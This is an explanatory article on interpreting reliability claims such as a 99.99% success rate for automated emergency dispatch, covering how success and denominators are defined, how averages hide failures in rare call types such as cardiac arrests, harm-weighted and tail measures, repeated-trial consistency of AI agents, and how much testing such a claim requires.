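# Reliability Claims for Automated Emergency Dispatch: What a 99.99% Success Rate Shows and What It Can Hide

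## How automated dispatch works and what its performance figures count

When someone calls 999 in Britain or 911 in North America, a call taker finds out where the emergency is and what has happened, and a dispatcher chooses an ambulance, fire engine or police car and sends it. Dispatch centres generally use computer-aided dispatch (CAD) software, which records each incident, tracks the vehicles and proposes which to send. An automated dispatch system does more of this work itself, and in some designs it classifies the call, chooses the vehicle and alerts its crew.

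People often sum up the reliability of an automated dispatch system in a headline figure, a single average or total. A typical one would be an assignment success rate of 99.99%. This is the share of dispatch requests for which the system successfully assigned a responder, under whatever definition of success the claimant uses. Most of the difficulty in interpreting the rate comes from that definition.

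Suppose a hypothetical city receives 1,000 emergency calls a day, or 365,000 a year, and 0.7% of them are for cardiac arrests. That is seven a day, or 2,555 a year. If 99.99% of all the city's calls succeed, 36 or 37 fail each year.

### One call, step by step

An emergency call has to cross the telephone network before any dispatch software can act on it. In England, the telephone company BT connects the call to an ambulance control room. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026) sets the rules for how ambulance services count and time their work. Under these rules, the record starts when BT first tries to connect the call (T0), and the next time recorded is when a call taker picks up and begins to talk (T1). A routing platform automatically diverts some calls to an ambulance service elsewhere in the country.

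Then someone has to establish where the emergency is. A mobile call may arrive with coordinates for the phone or with only a general area, and the caller may be ringing about a relative in another town. Staff therefore obtain the location of the incident itself under *Unified CAD Functional Requirements*, a checklist for buyers of dispatch software that grew out of a project the Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials (APCO) and a partner institute began in 2010. The software uses fixed rules to check that location against the centre's map file and work out which response area contains it. When the location fails the check, staff assign the area by hand.

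Classification also runs mostly on rules. Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2026), in *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty*, describe two widely used scripts whose questions branch according to the caller's answers. The answers sort the emergency into one of 30 to 40 chief complaints, each with 4 to 17 subtypes, and the subtype determines what kind of ambulance and crew the patient needs and how urgently. Machine learning, in which software derives patterns from past calls instead of following written rules, can be used at this step to estimate the chance of a condition such as cardiac arrest and alert the call taker. It can also be used to forecast demand so that managers can position ambulances in advance, as De Santis, Iannazzo and colleagues (2026) note in *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment*.

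The classification yields a priority. England has four categories for incidents that need an ambulance, from Category 1 (C1), the most urgent, to C4, and a fifth for calls that telephone advice will probably settle. Assigning a priority does not by itself dispatch an ambulance. For some C2 calls, NHS England allows up to 5 minutes for a clinical navigator to review the case and another 10 in a queue for a clinician's call, after which the incident returns to its original place in the ambulance queue. Services under extreme pressure may extend those limits to 10 and 30 minutes. Dispatch therefore depends partly on people and can involve waits that better software would not remove.

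The next step is choosing which units to send, which is probably what most people think of as automated dispatch. Many centres use response plans that list the number and type of units for each type of incident, with rules for exceptions. In one of APCO's examples, a centre sends an advanced life support ambulance to a call that needs only basic life support if that ambulance is at least a quarter of a mile closer than the nearest basic unit. The simplest rule is to send the closest available ambulance, but this doesn't account for the next call, which may come from a district whose only ambulance has just been dispatched.

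Optimization puts a number on that cost. In a scheme by Andersson and Värbrand (2007), which Guigues and colleagues set out in detail, the preparedness of a zone is

preparedness = (1/λ) × (γ₁/t₁ + γ₂/t₂ + …)

where λ is a weight for the zone's demand, t₁, t₂ and so on are the travel times of the free ambulances from the nearest outwards, and the weights γ shrink with each place in that order. Take a zone with λ = 2 and two free ambulances, 5 and 10 minutes away, with weights of 1 and 0.5. Its preparedness is ½ × (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.125. Send the nearer ambulance elsewhere and the other moves up to first place, which leaves ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. For the most urgent calls the scheme still sends the closest ambulance. For the rest it looks at every ambulance within a set travel time and picks the one whose departure leaves the worst-covered zone in the best shape. A system built this way will sometimes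 pass over the nearest ambulance on purpose, and whether that is a success or a failure depends on who is counting.

A dispatcher usually makes the final decision. In APCO's checklist, the software recommends units and the dispatcher can override it. Some large fire and ambulance centres give a "decision dispatcher" sole authority to assign units, and a colleague then runs the rest of the incident. COMPASS's *Emergency Dispatch Functional Area*, a requirements list from a planning agency in Idaho, puts vehicle dispatch "under center personnel control". Long-standing exceptions include monitored alarms, which can create an incident without a call taker, and automatic-aid agreements, which let agencies dispatch each other's units without a phone call. When software only recommends units, its success rate partly measures how well dispatchers corrected it.

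The crew still has to receive the alert, accept it and set off. *EMS Time Interval Definitions* (2024), from NASEMSO, the association of American state ambulance officials, has separate timestamps for the call, the notice to the unit, the acknowledgement, the departure, the arrival on scene, the arrival at the patient and any cancellation. In a tower block, the crew can reach the patient some minutes after arriving on scene. Records do not always include all these times. In a 2018 list of data fields, the State of Connecticut made the time of notification mandatory and the acknowledgement optional, so a record could comply without showing whether anyone in the ambulance had accepted the job.

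### What counts as an assignment

Whoever reports a success rate can choose which of these steps a request must reach to count as a success. The table shows invented results for 10,000 requests, which is ten days' work in the example city. Each row includes only requests that also passed the rows above it.

| Meaning of "assignment success" | Requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The software selected a unit | 9,999 | 99.99% |
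| The unit received the alert | 9,990 | 99.90% |
| The crew accepted | 9,900 | 99.00% |
| The unit was of the right kind | 9,600 | 96.00% |
| The unit arrived within the target time | 8,700 | 87.00% |

For the same calls and the same software, one request failed by the first definition and 1,300 failed by the last. A vendor could fairly object that late arrivals owe more to traffic and a shortage of ambulances than to its product. That is a good reason to report the figure in the first row, provided that the vendor states which definition it used.

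NHS England makes similar distinctions. It counts the units allocated to incidents separately from those that arrive, and it runs two clocks for the most urgent calls. A trained first responder, who may be a volunteer with a defibrillator and oxygen, can stop the C1 clock. The C1T clock covers only patients whom an ambulance service vehicle then transports, usually to hospital, and it stops when the first vehicle of the type that transports them arrives. In July 2026, the average was 8 minutes exactly for C1 and 9 minutes 41 seconds for C1T, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026). Because C1T leaves out patients who were not transported, the two averages cover somewhat different incidents, and the gap between them is only a rough measure of the wait for the right vehicle.

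A standard measure for the last row of the table is coverage, which De Santis and colleagues define as the percentage of calls with a response time within a preset target.

Even when dispatch sends the right kind of unit for the code, the call taker may have entered the wrong code. Under-triage means giving a case a lower priority than it needs, as when a call taker codes a cardiac arrest as C3. Over-triage is the opposite error, such as sending an ambulance on blue lights for a sprained ankle. NHS England requires services to report each incident under the code in place just before the first unit arrived, and forbids them to change it afterwards. A cardiac arrest coded as C3 that waited 90 minutes would therefore fall within the two hours that the C3 standard sets for nine in ten incidents. De Santis and colleagues note that crews revise the severity code on scene fairly often, because the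 first assessment happens over the telephone.

### Out of how many?

The choice of denominator can change a success rate as much as the definition of success can. Suppose that people in the example city make 365,000 emergency calls in a year and, for simplicity, that every call needs a unit. In one call out of a hundred, the caller hangs up or the line drops before anyone answers, leaving 361,350 calls received. The software rejects 11,350 of these, mostly because it cannot validate the address, and staff handle them by hand. It accepts the other 350,000 requests and assigns a unit to 349,965 of them.

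The success rate is 99.99% when measured against requests accepted, 96.85% against calls received, and 95.88% against calls dialled. Some of the patients counted as failures in the two lower figures will still have got an ambulance, from a dispatcher working by hand or by calling again, but the automated system did not send it.

In practice, many emergency calls don't need a vehicle. NHS England's *AQI Statistical Note* (2026) reports 888,848 answered 999 calls in England in May 2026, 832,089 incidents and 669,592 face-to-face responses. Responses were therefore 75% of calls and 80% of incidents, but these gaps don't measure failure, because several people may ring about one crash, telephone advice settles many incidents, and some incidents reach the service through the non-emergency number 111. Control rooms also receive transfers from 111 and calls from clinicians and police. *National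 Ambulance Data* (2026), from the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE), puts contacts of all kinds at 13.8 million in the year to March 2026, compared with nearly 10 million answered 999 calls.

Two of the official exclusions deserve more suspicion. NHS England leaves calls that callers abandon before anyone answers out of its counts of both calls and contacts. And when a service facing a surge in demand neither resolves a call by telephone nor sends anyone, the call is not counted as an incident. A success rate that uses incidents as its denominator would therefore omit some of the worst outcomes instead of counting them as failures.

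### Alerts and true cases

Software that flags a condition needs a different set of measures, because it can go wrong in two directions. Assume that the example city installs a model that alerts call takers to probable cardiac arrests, and that a year of calls turns out like this:

| | Cardiac arrest | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2,044 | 7,249 | 9,293 |
| No alert | 511 | 355,196 | 355,707 |
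| Total | 2,555 | 362,445 | 365,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cardiac arrests that the system detects, here 2,044 of 2,555, or 80%. Specificity is the share of calls without a cardiac arrest that it leaves unflagged, here 355,196 of 362,445, or 98%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are for actual cardiac arrests, here 2,044 of 9,293, or 22%, so nearly four in five alerts are false alarms.

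That low positive predictive value comes largely from the base rate, the share of all calls that are of a given kind, which for arrests in this city is 0.7%. If the base rate doubled to 1.4% and the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the value would rise to 36%. Because the value depends on the city as well as the model, a model needs external validation, which means testing it on data from a place or population that its builders did not use, such as a second city with older residents and other accents. A centre can also try a system in shadow mode, in which the software runs on live calls and logs its output while staff dispatch as before, without acting on it.

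### Times, uptime and the whole chain

Latency is the time between two events, and a latency figure should state which two. Suppose a call comes in at 12:00:00, the unit gets its alert at 12:01:10 and it reaches the scene at 12:08:40. NASEMSO's "total unit response time" starts at the alert, so it is 7 minutes 30 seconds. De Santis and colleagues measure from the call, which gives 8 minutes 40 seconds. *Management and Visualization Tools for Emergency Medical Services* (Guigues, Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) lists another version that runs until the hospital takes over the patient.

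Agencies usually report a set of such times as a mean and a percentile, the value that a stated share of measurements does not exceed. In NHS England's figures, the 90th percentile for C1 calls in England in July 2026 was 14 minutes 23 seconds, so about nine responses in ten took that long or less. The percentile does not show how long the others took. A tail failure is a failure among those slowest responses or in rare kinds of cases, and it barely changes an average. If one of the city's 1,000 callers on a given day waits an extra hour, the day's mean rises by 3.6 seconds.

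Availability, or uptime, is the share of time, or of requests, for which a system works as specified. At 99.99% availability, the city's system would be down for about 53 minutes a year if measured by time, or fail 36 or 37 callers a year if measured by requests. The two measures are not equivalent, since 53 minutes of downtime on a stormy Saturday night would affect many more callers than 53 minutes before dawn.

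All of these rates may describe one component, whereas the patient depends on every link. Suppose that five steps (network delivery, classification, choice of unit, alert and acknowledgement) each succeed 99.99% of the time. If they fail independently, so that trouble at one step has no bearing on trouble at another, the chance that all five succeed is

0.9999 × 0.9999 × 0.9999 × 0.9999 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.9995

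or 99.95%. In the example city that turns 36 or 37 failures a year into about 182. Spread evenly over all calls, the 182 would include one or two cardiac arrests, though nothing in the calculation obliges them to spread evenly. Dependence between the steps cannot make the total much worse. Five failure rates of 0.01% add up to at most 0.05%, and if the same unlucky calls failed at every step the chain would still succeed 99.99% of the time.

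Dependence between failures matters far more when a system relies on backups. If two dispatch servers each fail on one request in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one request in 100 million. But if both servers share a power supply, its loss is a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several components meant to back each other up. If power loss causes most of each server's failures, the pair will fail nearly as often as one server alone.

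## How an average success rate hides failures in rare cases

Failures can cluster in particular kinds of calls as well as in particular components. An overall success rate doesn't show this, because it is an average weighted by how common each kind of call is.

### The average as a weighted sum

Divide a year's N calls into groups that don't overlap. If group 1 has n₁ calls and s₁ of them succeed, its own success rate is r₁ = s₁/n₁, and likewise for the other groups. The overall rate R is all the successes divided by all the calls:

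R = (s₁ + s₂ + …)/N = (n₁/N) × r₁ + (n₂/N) × r₂ + …

The overall success rate is an average of the rates for each group of calls, weighted by each group's share of calls. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example with an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software. The agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts at one task and 80% at another, and the harder task makes up three-quarters of the work. Its overall rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which doesn't describe its performance on either task well.

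In the example city, a success rate of 99.99% leaves an average of 36.5 failures a year. If they spread evenly over all calls, one would fall on a cardiac arrest about every four years. If they all fell on cardiac arrests, 36.5 of the 2,555 would fail and the success rate for arrests would be about 98.6%. The headline figure would be the same:

0.007 × 0.9857 + 0.993 × 1 = 0.9999

So 99.99% is compatible with one failed arrest every four years and with one every ten days.

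More generally, if the overall success rate is R and a group makes up a share w of all calls, the group's success rate can be as low as 1 − (1 − R)/w. When R is 99.99%, a group that makes up 0.01% of calls can have a success rate of zero. If the city received 36 emergency texts a year from deaf residents and lost all of them, it could still report a 99.99% success rate.

The overall success rate can also rise while the deadliest failures become more common. Suppose a system handles the same number of calls each year, but fails on 7 cardiac arrest calls and 30 other calls in the first year, and on 20 cardiac arrest calls and 10 other calls in the second. Total failures drop from 37 to 30, so the success rate rises, but failures on cardiac arrest calls nearly triple.

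### A detector that never detects anything

Accuracy, the share of calls that a detector labels correctly, has the same weakness. It too is a weighted sum:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

A cardiac arrest detector that never raises an alert has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, so at a base rate of 0.7% it is 99.3% accurate. The example city's detector, which catches 80% of arrests with a specificity of 98%, is only 97.9% accurate. If the city chose between them on accuracy alone, it would pick the one that never raises an alert and lose the alerts on 2,044 arrests a year.

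A detector that raises more false alerts than true ones is less accurate than one that never alerts, because a missed cardiac arrest and a false alarm lower accuracy by the same amount. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox.

In real data too, the system that finds more of the rare cases can have the lower accuracy. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, compared a machine learning model with human dispatchers on Copenhagen calls, 0.7% of which were for cardiac arrests. The dispatchers had a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 99.6%, and the model had 85.0% and 97.4%. Their overall accuracy was therefore about 99.5% for the dispatchers and 97.3% for the model. A detector that never alerted would have been 99.3% accurate, higher than the model, although the model found the most arrests.

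### Why failures cluster

There are good reasons to expect dispatch failures to be spread unevenly across calls. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 studies of how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest over the telephone, and found that confusion about breathing was a frequent reason for missing one. A patient whose heart has stopped may go on gasping for a while (agonal breathing), so the caller may reasonably report that he is breathing. Seizures delay the questions about breathing, and in one study callers had given contradictory accounts of the patient's consciousness in 54% of the missed arrests. Software listening to the same callers would get the same misleading evidence as the human dispatchers did.

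Automation probably adds its own clusters of failures. A speech recogniser trained mostly on native speakers will tend to do worse with callers who have a strong accent or are speaking a second language. An address check will reject every address on a new housing estate until someone updates the map. A model trained on past calls has few examples of rare emergencies, and callers may describe an ordinary emergency in words that don't appear in the training data.

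These conditions also tend to coincide. A flood produces a surge of calls over poor connections from people who can't give an address, when most ambulances are already out. A system that handles each difficulty well enough when it occurs alone could still fail on many of the calls during the flood.

### Groups that nobody labelled

An analyst can calculate the success rate for a group of calls only if the records identify that group. If the records don't include the caller's language, for example, the analyst can't calculate the rate for Polish speakers. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this problem hidden stratification. A good overall score can conceal poor performance on an unrecognised subset of cases. They add that serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones,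 so the patients in the neglected subset may also be the sickest.

One X-ray model detected 98.1% of hip fractures, but when a radiologist labelled the fractures by type, it turned out to have detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Another model looked for collapsed lungs, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in its test set already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. Its score for ranking true cases above other X-rays, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for lungs with a drain and 0.77 for lungs without one. The model had apparently learned to detect the treatment, and it did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were in danger.

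A dispatch model could make a similar mistake. Kirby and colleagues report that dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest sooner when the caller says the patient is dead, which callers are more likely to say when nobody saw the collapse. A model that relied on such statements would do worse on witnessed collapses, where help is more likely to arrive in time.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden groups. An expert can list and label the likely groups in advance, but will miss any they don't think of. An auditor can search the errors for patterns, which is how the team found the chest drains, but may miss a very rare group. Clustering software can group similar cases and compare error rates between the clusters. This worked well on the lung X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, but it found no useful division in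 a set of bone and joint X-rays.

In a larger trial of clustering, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 clusters and measured a model's sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts it detected. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, but only from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded attributes such as age, sex and race. The method produces some of that spread because it sorts images partly by the model's predictions. A cluster made up almost entirely of positive predictions will have high sensitivity and low specificity whoever the patients are, and the cluster with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of 2%. But two clusters with similar recorded characteristics also differed in sensitivity by 24 percentage points, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

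Clustering may also overlook problems with the signal itself. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes neural networks to ignore incidental variation in their inputs, so clusters built from a network's internal representation may not reflect that variation. In dispatch, an example would be a crackling line or a background siren.

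When a system mistakes a cardiac arrest for a faint, the call is recorded as a faint and isn't counted among the arrests. The system's success rate for calls coded as arrests could then look nearly perfect even if it missed many of them. An evaluator has to get the true condition from another source, as Blomberg and colleagues did by matching calls to the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry.

### Measures that give weight to rare failures

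Suppose the example city gives every failed call a harm score: 100 for a cardiac arrest, 10 for any other serious emergency and 1 for a minor one. These scores are invented, and a real city would have to debate what they should be. Serious emergencies other than cardiac arrests make up 10% of the city's calls, or 36,500 a year. Four systems each fail on 36 calls in a year.

| System | Failed calls (arrest / serious / minor) | Overall success | Worst-subgroup success | Total harm | Mean harm in the ten worst calls |
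|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 4 / 32 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 72 | 4.6 |
| B | 0 / 36 / 0 | 99.99% | 99.90% | 360 | 10.0 |
| C | 3 / 3 / 30 | 99.99% | 99.88% | 360 | 33.4 |
| D | 36 / 0 / 0 | 99.99% | 98.59% | 3,600 | 100.0 |

The worst-subgroup rate is the lowest of r₁, r₂ and so on. It immediately reveals the problem with system D, but it barely distinguishes B from C and doesn't measure how much harm a failure does.

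Harm-weighted expected loss does take account of it. If f₁ is the failure rate in group 1 and h₁ the harm from one failure there, then

expected loss per call = (n₁/N) × f₁ × h₁ + (n₂/N) × f₂ × h₂ + …

Multiplying the average harm per call by the 365,000 calls gives the total harm in the table. System D does 50 times as much harm as system A, even though they have the same success rate. Systems B and C both total 360, though, because a few disasters can produce the same average harm as many lesser failures.

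Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem when they scored the safety of AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, with 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that commits high-severity violations on 1% of tasks and one that commits low-severity violations on 4% would both score 0.99. They therefore report severity separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't offset a rare catastrophe.

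Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the mean loss in the worst stated share of cases. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give a general formula. If L is the loss on a call and α is the share of calls in the tail, then

CVaR = the lowest value, over all thresholds t, of t + (1/α) × the average of max(L − t, 0)

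For the last column of the table, α is 10/365,000. System C's ten worst calls are three arrests, three other serious emergencies and four minor ones. The best threshold is t = 1, and the total harm above it is 3 × 99 + 3 × 9 = 324, so the measure is 1 + 324/10 = 33.4. Averaging the ten scores directly gives the same answer. This measure separates B from C only because the tail is small. If α were large enough to cover all 36 failures, conditional value at risk would be the expected loss divided by α, and B and C would tie again.

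A percentile is no substitute, because it ignores the size of everything beyond it, as *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) explains.

### The same call, eight times

An evaluator can calculate all of these measures from one attempt at each call. But software built on a language model may respond differently each time it handles the same call, so it also helps to replay a recorded call several times. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced a measure of this consistency called pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If each attempt at a task has a 90% chance of success, the chance that eight attempts all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

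To estimate pass^k for one call from n replays, of which c succeed, evaluators divide the number of ways to pick k replays from the c successes by the number of ways to pick k from all n. With 18 successes in 20 replays and k = 8, the estimate is 0.35. Raising 18/20 to the eighth power gives 0.43, but according to Milletarì and Kundu, this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

When calls differ in difficulty, pass^8 has to be calculated for each call before averaging across calls. For example, two systems might be tested on the same ten recorded calls. The first succeeds on 90% of its attempts at every call, while the second always succeeds on nine calls and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. An evaluator who raised the overall average to the eighth power would get 43% for both.

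The steady system's higher score doesn't help the tenth caller, whose calls could fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency of outcome, which gives a task that always fails the same score as one that always succeeds. Reports therefore need to show consistency alongside the success rate for each kind of call.

Recent tests of AI agents show a mixture of the two patterns. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have completed only about 0.03% of the tasks every time. Its failures were therefore heavily concentrated in some tasks. On the tasks it did not complete every time, it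 succeeded on only about 36% of attempts. Qwen3.8-27B was more erratic, completing 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

*Bank-World* (2026) found similar extremes in a smaller test of 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while an Opus model completed six tasks every time and failed eight every time. The paper cautions that an all-success score is a probability for future attempts only if the attempts are independent and the set-up stays fixed, so eight replays on one overloaded server would not qualify.

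None of these tests involved emergency calls, and their success rates are far below 99.99%. They do suggest that running each task only once is not enough, though *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) identifies this as a common practice. They also give little support to the assumption that reliability will improve as models get better. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy improved much more, though they used just two benchmarks.

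### Objections to worst-case measures

Worst-case measures rest on few cases, so chance has a large effect on them. The 90.0% sensitivity for subtle hip fractures came from 38 cases, about four of which were missed. Chance has an even larger effect when an evaluator picks the worst of many groups. Suppose an evaluator has 100 test calls from each of 50 neighbourhoods, and the system's true success rate is 99% in all of them. There is about a 60% chance that at least one neighbourhood will show 96% or less through bad luck alone. Estimates of conditional value at risk have the same problem. Mulumudi and colleagues derive error bounds that double when the share of cases in the tail is halved, and when losses are prone to extremes, a single observation can change which option looks best.

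That is a sound objection to ranking systems by their lowest observed score, but a weak defence of the average, which rests on the same small number of arrests and hides how small it is. It is better to give a range of uncertainty for every group, as the software toolbox *meval* (2025) does. The toolbox also lets users set a minimum group size, which reduces false alarms but excludes the rarest groups. Pooling the groups gives steadier estimates, but *SureMap* (2024) notes that these are biased unless the system performs equally well for all of them, which is the assumption in doubt.

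Replaying the same calls does little to make the estimated success rate more precise, because 20 recorded arrests replayed 20 times are still only 20 different arrests. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error of the average, a measure of its likely sampling error, was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 0.025, which greatly understates the error.

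The choice of groups can also decide the result. System D succeeds on 98.59% of cardiac arrests, but if its vendor merges arrests with other serious emergencies, the worst-subgroup rate becomes 99.91%. A critic could instead keep splitting the calls by age, district and hour until the system had failed on every call in some tiny group. Evaluators can prevent most of this by fixing the groups and the lowest acceptable results before the test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting such minimums in advance and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. Conditional value at risk uses harm scores instead of groups, but people can dispute those too.

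There is also a risk of rewarding needless caution. Software that sent a full cardiac arrest response to all 1,000 of the city's daily calls would never miss an arrest, but the city would soon run out of ambulances. A more realistic example comes from Copenhagen, where Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had acted on every alert from the model, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised.

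Whether 28 unnecessary ambulances are too many depends on the harm scores, which must cover false alarms as well as misses. If a missed arrest scores 100 and an unnecessary ambulance scores 1, acting on the alerts avoids 5,400 points of harm and adds 1,519. If a missed arrest scores less than 28 on the same scale, the extra ambulances do more harm than good. The objection is therefore valid against a measure that counts only missed emergencies, but not against one that also counts false alarms. The number of unnecessary ambulances per life saved would be well above 28, because recognising an arrest often isn't enough to save the patient. Kirby and colleagues put survival to hospital discharge in Europe at 11.7%.

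## How much testing a 99.99% claim needs

A system that fails on one call in 2,000 has about an 8% chance of handling its first 5,000 calls without a failure. A clean record is therefore weak evidence unless the test is long enough that a worse system would probably have failed. For a 99.99% claim, that takes about 30,000 cases, all of the kind the claim is about.

### Tests with no failures

Suppose that a system has the same chance p of failing on every call, and that one failure has no bearing on the next. The chance that it handles n calls without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence sets p at the limit of the claim and chooses n so that this chance is 5%:

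(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, n = −2.9957 / −0.000100005, which rounds up to 29,956.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence means software worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test. It doesn't mean the software has a 95% probability of meeting the claim, because that probability also depends on how likely the software was to meet it before testing.

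For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper limit on the failure rate after n cases with no failures is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out only death rates above about 1%.

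The example city, with 1,000 calls a day, would take 30 days to collect 29,956 calls. It has 2,555 cardiac arrests a year, so supporting the same claim for arrests would take 11.7 years without a failure. After one year without a failure, the city could claim a success rate for arrests of at least 99.88%, because 3/2,555 is about 0.12%. Drug safety specialists apply the rule to subgroups in the same way, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, for example to set an upper limit on the rate of an unseen side effect in one age group. Twelve cities of the same size could pool their data on arrests and finish in a year, if the system works equally well in all of them.

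It is better to test the dispatch chain from end to end than to test each step separately and combine the limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits makes the estimate even more pessimistic. If each of the five steps handled 30,000 test calls without a failure, the limits would add up to 0.05%, compared with 0.01% if 30,000 calls went through the whole chain without a failure.

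### When some cases fail

A good system can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of handling 29,956 calls without one. A tester can allow for some failures by running a longer test:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Days of all calls | Years of cardiac arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 30 | 11.7 |
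| 1 | about 47,400 | 47 | 18.6 |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 63 | 24.6 |
| 3 | about 77,500 | 78 | 30.3 |

The tester has to set the number of allowed failures in the acceptance plan before testing starts. Suppose a vendor plans for no failures, has one, and then extends the test to 47,400 calls. A system with a true success rate of exactly 99.99% would pass either the original or the extended test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that figure.

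Once failures have occurred, a report should give the range of true failure rates that fit the data. The Clopper-Pearson, or "exact", interval calculates this range from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of failures. At the upper limit of a 95% interval, the chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is 2.5%. At the lower limit, the chance of seeing that number or more is 2.5%. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the example of an inspector who finds four defective items among 20. The observed rate is 20%, and the exact 90% interval runs from 7.1% to 40.0%.

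For the example city, the exact 95% intervals would be:

| Result | Observed success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 30,000 calls | 100% | 99.988% to 100% |
| 3 failures in 30,000 calls | 99.99% | 99.971% to 99.998% |
| 36 failures in 365,000 calls | 99.99% | 99.986% to 99.993% |
| 1 failure in 2,555 cardiac arrests | 99.96% | 99.78% to 99.999% |

An observed success rate of 99.99% over a year doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 99.99%. Establishing that at 95% confidence would require no more than 26 failures in the year's 365,000 calls.

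The first row falls slightly short of 99.99%, even though 30,000 clean calls were enough before, because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. Its upper limit on the failure rate after n clean calls is about 3.7/n, so a tester using it would need 36,887 clean calls to support 99.99%. Either convention is reasonable, but a report should state which it uses.

The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, does not work here. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, point out that when there are no failures it gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the tester had proved the system perfect. They also calculate how many cases it takes to estimate a failure rate rather than just put a limit on it. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 40% either way takes about 340,000 cases with the exact method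 and about 250,000 with the Wilson method, a less cautious formula that they judge the best overall of four. In the example city, 340,000 calls take just over 11 months to accumulate, and 340,000 cardiac arrests take 133 years.

### What the calculation assumes

All of these numbers depend on independent cases, a stable mix of calls, unchanged software and reliable detection of failures. A dispatch centre can easily violate any of these conditions.

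Failures are often not independent. A crashed server or a bad map file can cause a run of them, with long stretches of successful calls between runs. Salako and Zhao represent this with a model that has one number for the overall failure rate and another for the chance that a failure follows a failure. If the overall rate is 1 in 10,000 and the call after a failure has a 90% chance of also failing, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the chance of a failure after a success is only about 1 in 100,000. The system then has a 74% chance of handling 29,956 calls without a failure, compared with 5% if failures were independent. The tester would need about 300,000 calls to bring that chance down to 5%.

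Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make reliability assessments extremely optimistic. They accept that the assumption can be reasonable when demands are rare and the system effectively resets between them, as might be true of an emergency shutdown system. The assumption poorly describes a control room on a stormy night, when hundreds of calls share the same queue.

The mix of calls also has to stay the same. A system might never fail on ordinary days but fail on 2% of calls on four storm days a year, each with 2,000 calls. It would then fail 160 times a year, more than four times the claimed rate. If the storm days fall at random, a 30-day test has about a 71% chance of missing them all. A longer test helps, and so does choosing the dates, because the city will probably learn little about New Year's Eve from 30 days in June.

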